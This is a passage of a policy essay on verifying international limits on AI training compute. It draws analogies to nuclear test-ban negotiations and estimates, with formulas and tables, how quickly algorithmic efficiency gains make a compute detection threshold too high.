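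A calibration explosion at Semipalatinsk remained useful for as long as the Soviets tested there, but computing equipment changes much faster than rock. The energy a chip uses for each operation varies widely with the type of chip and the format of the numbers, so the two sides would need to repeat the calibration for each important new chip. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, chips less than a year old will always make up about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and a calibration done today would cover only about 40 percent of it a year from now.

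### Limit compute or capability?

Test-ban negotiators had to choose between seismic magnitude, which scientists could measure, and yield, which mattered more. AI negotiators face a similar choice between compute and what a model can do.

Compute is useful because developers know it before the model exists, but Daley defends it only as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself." The same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability differed between developers by up to a factor of 61. A compute limit would therefore restrict the less efficient developer more, much as a magnitude limit would have restricted the Soviets more. Both sides would also know that the other might be improving in secret.

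The relation between the measured quantity and the danger also changes over time. It changed somewhat for nuclear weapons, because more accurate missiles could destroy the same target with smaller warheads. In AI, it changes fast enough to determine how long a limit lasts.

### How quickly would a detection limit become too high?

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes *C₀* operations to train today and that better methods and data reduce this by a factor *r* every year. After *t* years it takes

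C = C₀ / r^t

If monitors can find only runs larger than *D*, training that ability drops below their detection limit after

t = log(C₀/D) / log(r)

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes *C₀* = 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* = 3 each year. It will then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four. After about 2.1 years, monitoring that detects only training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP could miss a run that produces the ability.

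The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 8.4 months from the same research, or 2.7-fold a year. But the models dated from 2012 to 2023, and most newer estimates of the yearly rate are higher.

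The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts annual algorithmic progress at twofold to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the fastest of these estimates.

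| Yearly fall in compute needs | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes, in two years | In four years | Time until below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe over four years, because it implies that a single H100 could do in about five hours what now takes 100,000 of them a month. The sixtyfold figure is also partly based on some unusually inefficient models. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* preferred the median for that reason, but pointed out that several ability levels without those models still showed high rates, equivalent to 16-fold to 26-fold a year.

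Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over its sample period, while the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. Matching an old model is much easier than advancing the frontier. A treaty must forbid the same dangerous ability for years, so the second measure becomes more relevant as that ability gets older.

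Other evidence points to slower change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best test scores developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Predictions from earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six tests, but attainable scores in mathematics kept rising. A dangerous ability that depends on mathematics might therefore come to need less compute sooner than one that doesn't.

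Many improvements also work best in large training runs. In an experiment Ho describes, switching from an older model design to the modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern holds generally, someone restricted to small runs would gain less than the average rates suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point. However, a treaty that capped compute would create a long-term shortage, and the paper adds that such a shortage might lead researchers to develop methods for small runs.

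Better data probably explain much of the progress. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early example in which the small model kept 97 percent of the stronger model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, whose outputs could then be used to train new models below the limit. An agreement that restricted research into new methods but did not cover distillation would still allow this.

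Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. MIRI put the cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at about a million dollars, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP should cost about $100 million. If prices kept falling at that rate and the compute needed for a given ability also fell threefold a year, training a model with the same ability as the $100 million one would cost about $250,000 in four years.

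If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls between twofold and tenfold a year, a detection limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would be adequate for between one and a little over three years. This assumes that the ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, but nobody knows the actual figure. Restrictions on research could slow this decline, but Barnett considers past progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make people forget methods they have learned.

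### A category instead of a number

The nuclear powers settled on zero when they could not agree on a small permitted yield. AI training has no equivalent zero, because a ban on all training would cover spam filters and student projects, and no physical change marks a boundary at a particular number of operations, as the start of a self-sustaining chain reaction does in nuclear testing. A ban on training "dangerous" or "superintelligent" models would target the concern directly, but governments would have to agree on what those words mean and how to recognise such a model before it exists.

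Complete bans are also harder to monitor in one respect. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few secret weapons matter much more when none are allowed. A single secret model more capable than any that competitors are allowed to train could likewise be very valuable.

A narrower category might work, such as Daley's example of a rule that developers must declare every run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. As with a zero limit, finding an undeclared cluster far above that size would be enough to establish a violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to measure how much it had computed. The agreement would still need a number to exempt small runs, but governments may find that number easier to agree on because it would determine who has to report, not what is safe.

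### A high trigger or a low one

The table shows how much monitors would gain from a high training trigger by comparing one that satellites could help check with one a hundred times lower that outsiders could not reliably check.

| | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Runs at or near today's frontier, unless someone hides the cluster well | Declared runs costing a million dollars or more; hidden ones only with help from inspectors, informants or intelligence agencies |
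| What it misses | Every smaller run, however dangerous the model | A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could reach the trigger in a month |
| What it legitimises | All training below 10²⁶ FLOP, including more capable models as methods improve | Training below 10²⁴ FLOP, and demands to inspect many ordinary computing sites |

Governments could start using the high trigger soon and would have fewer false alarms to argue about, but it would become less effective over time. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a legal run just below 10²⁶ FLOP could match one that takes 9 × 10²⁶ today, more than xAI used for Grok 4. A high limit may also reduce pressure for a lower one. Ifft recalls that arms control advocates disliked the 1974 treaty because they thought it would delay a complete ban, and that some objected because it seemed to legitimise peaceful nuclear explosions.

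The low trigger would restrain compliant governments more than cheating ones. This problem is more serious than it was for tiny nuclear experiments, because a hidden training run could produce something much more valuable. But imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of getting caught only has to be high enough compared with what a cheat would gain. A clear rule also gives employees a definite violation to report.

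A low trigger also lasts longer. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a trigger at 10²⁴ would cover it for about four years with the compute needed falling threefold a year, or two years at Ho's tenfold rate. In that time, monitors would have to learn to find training runs a hundred times smaller.
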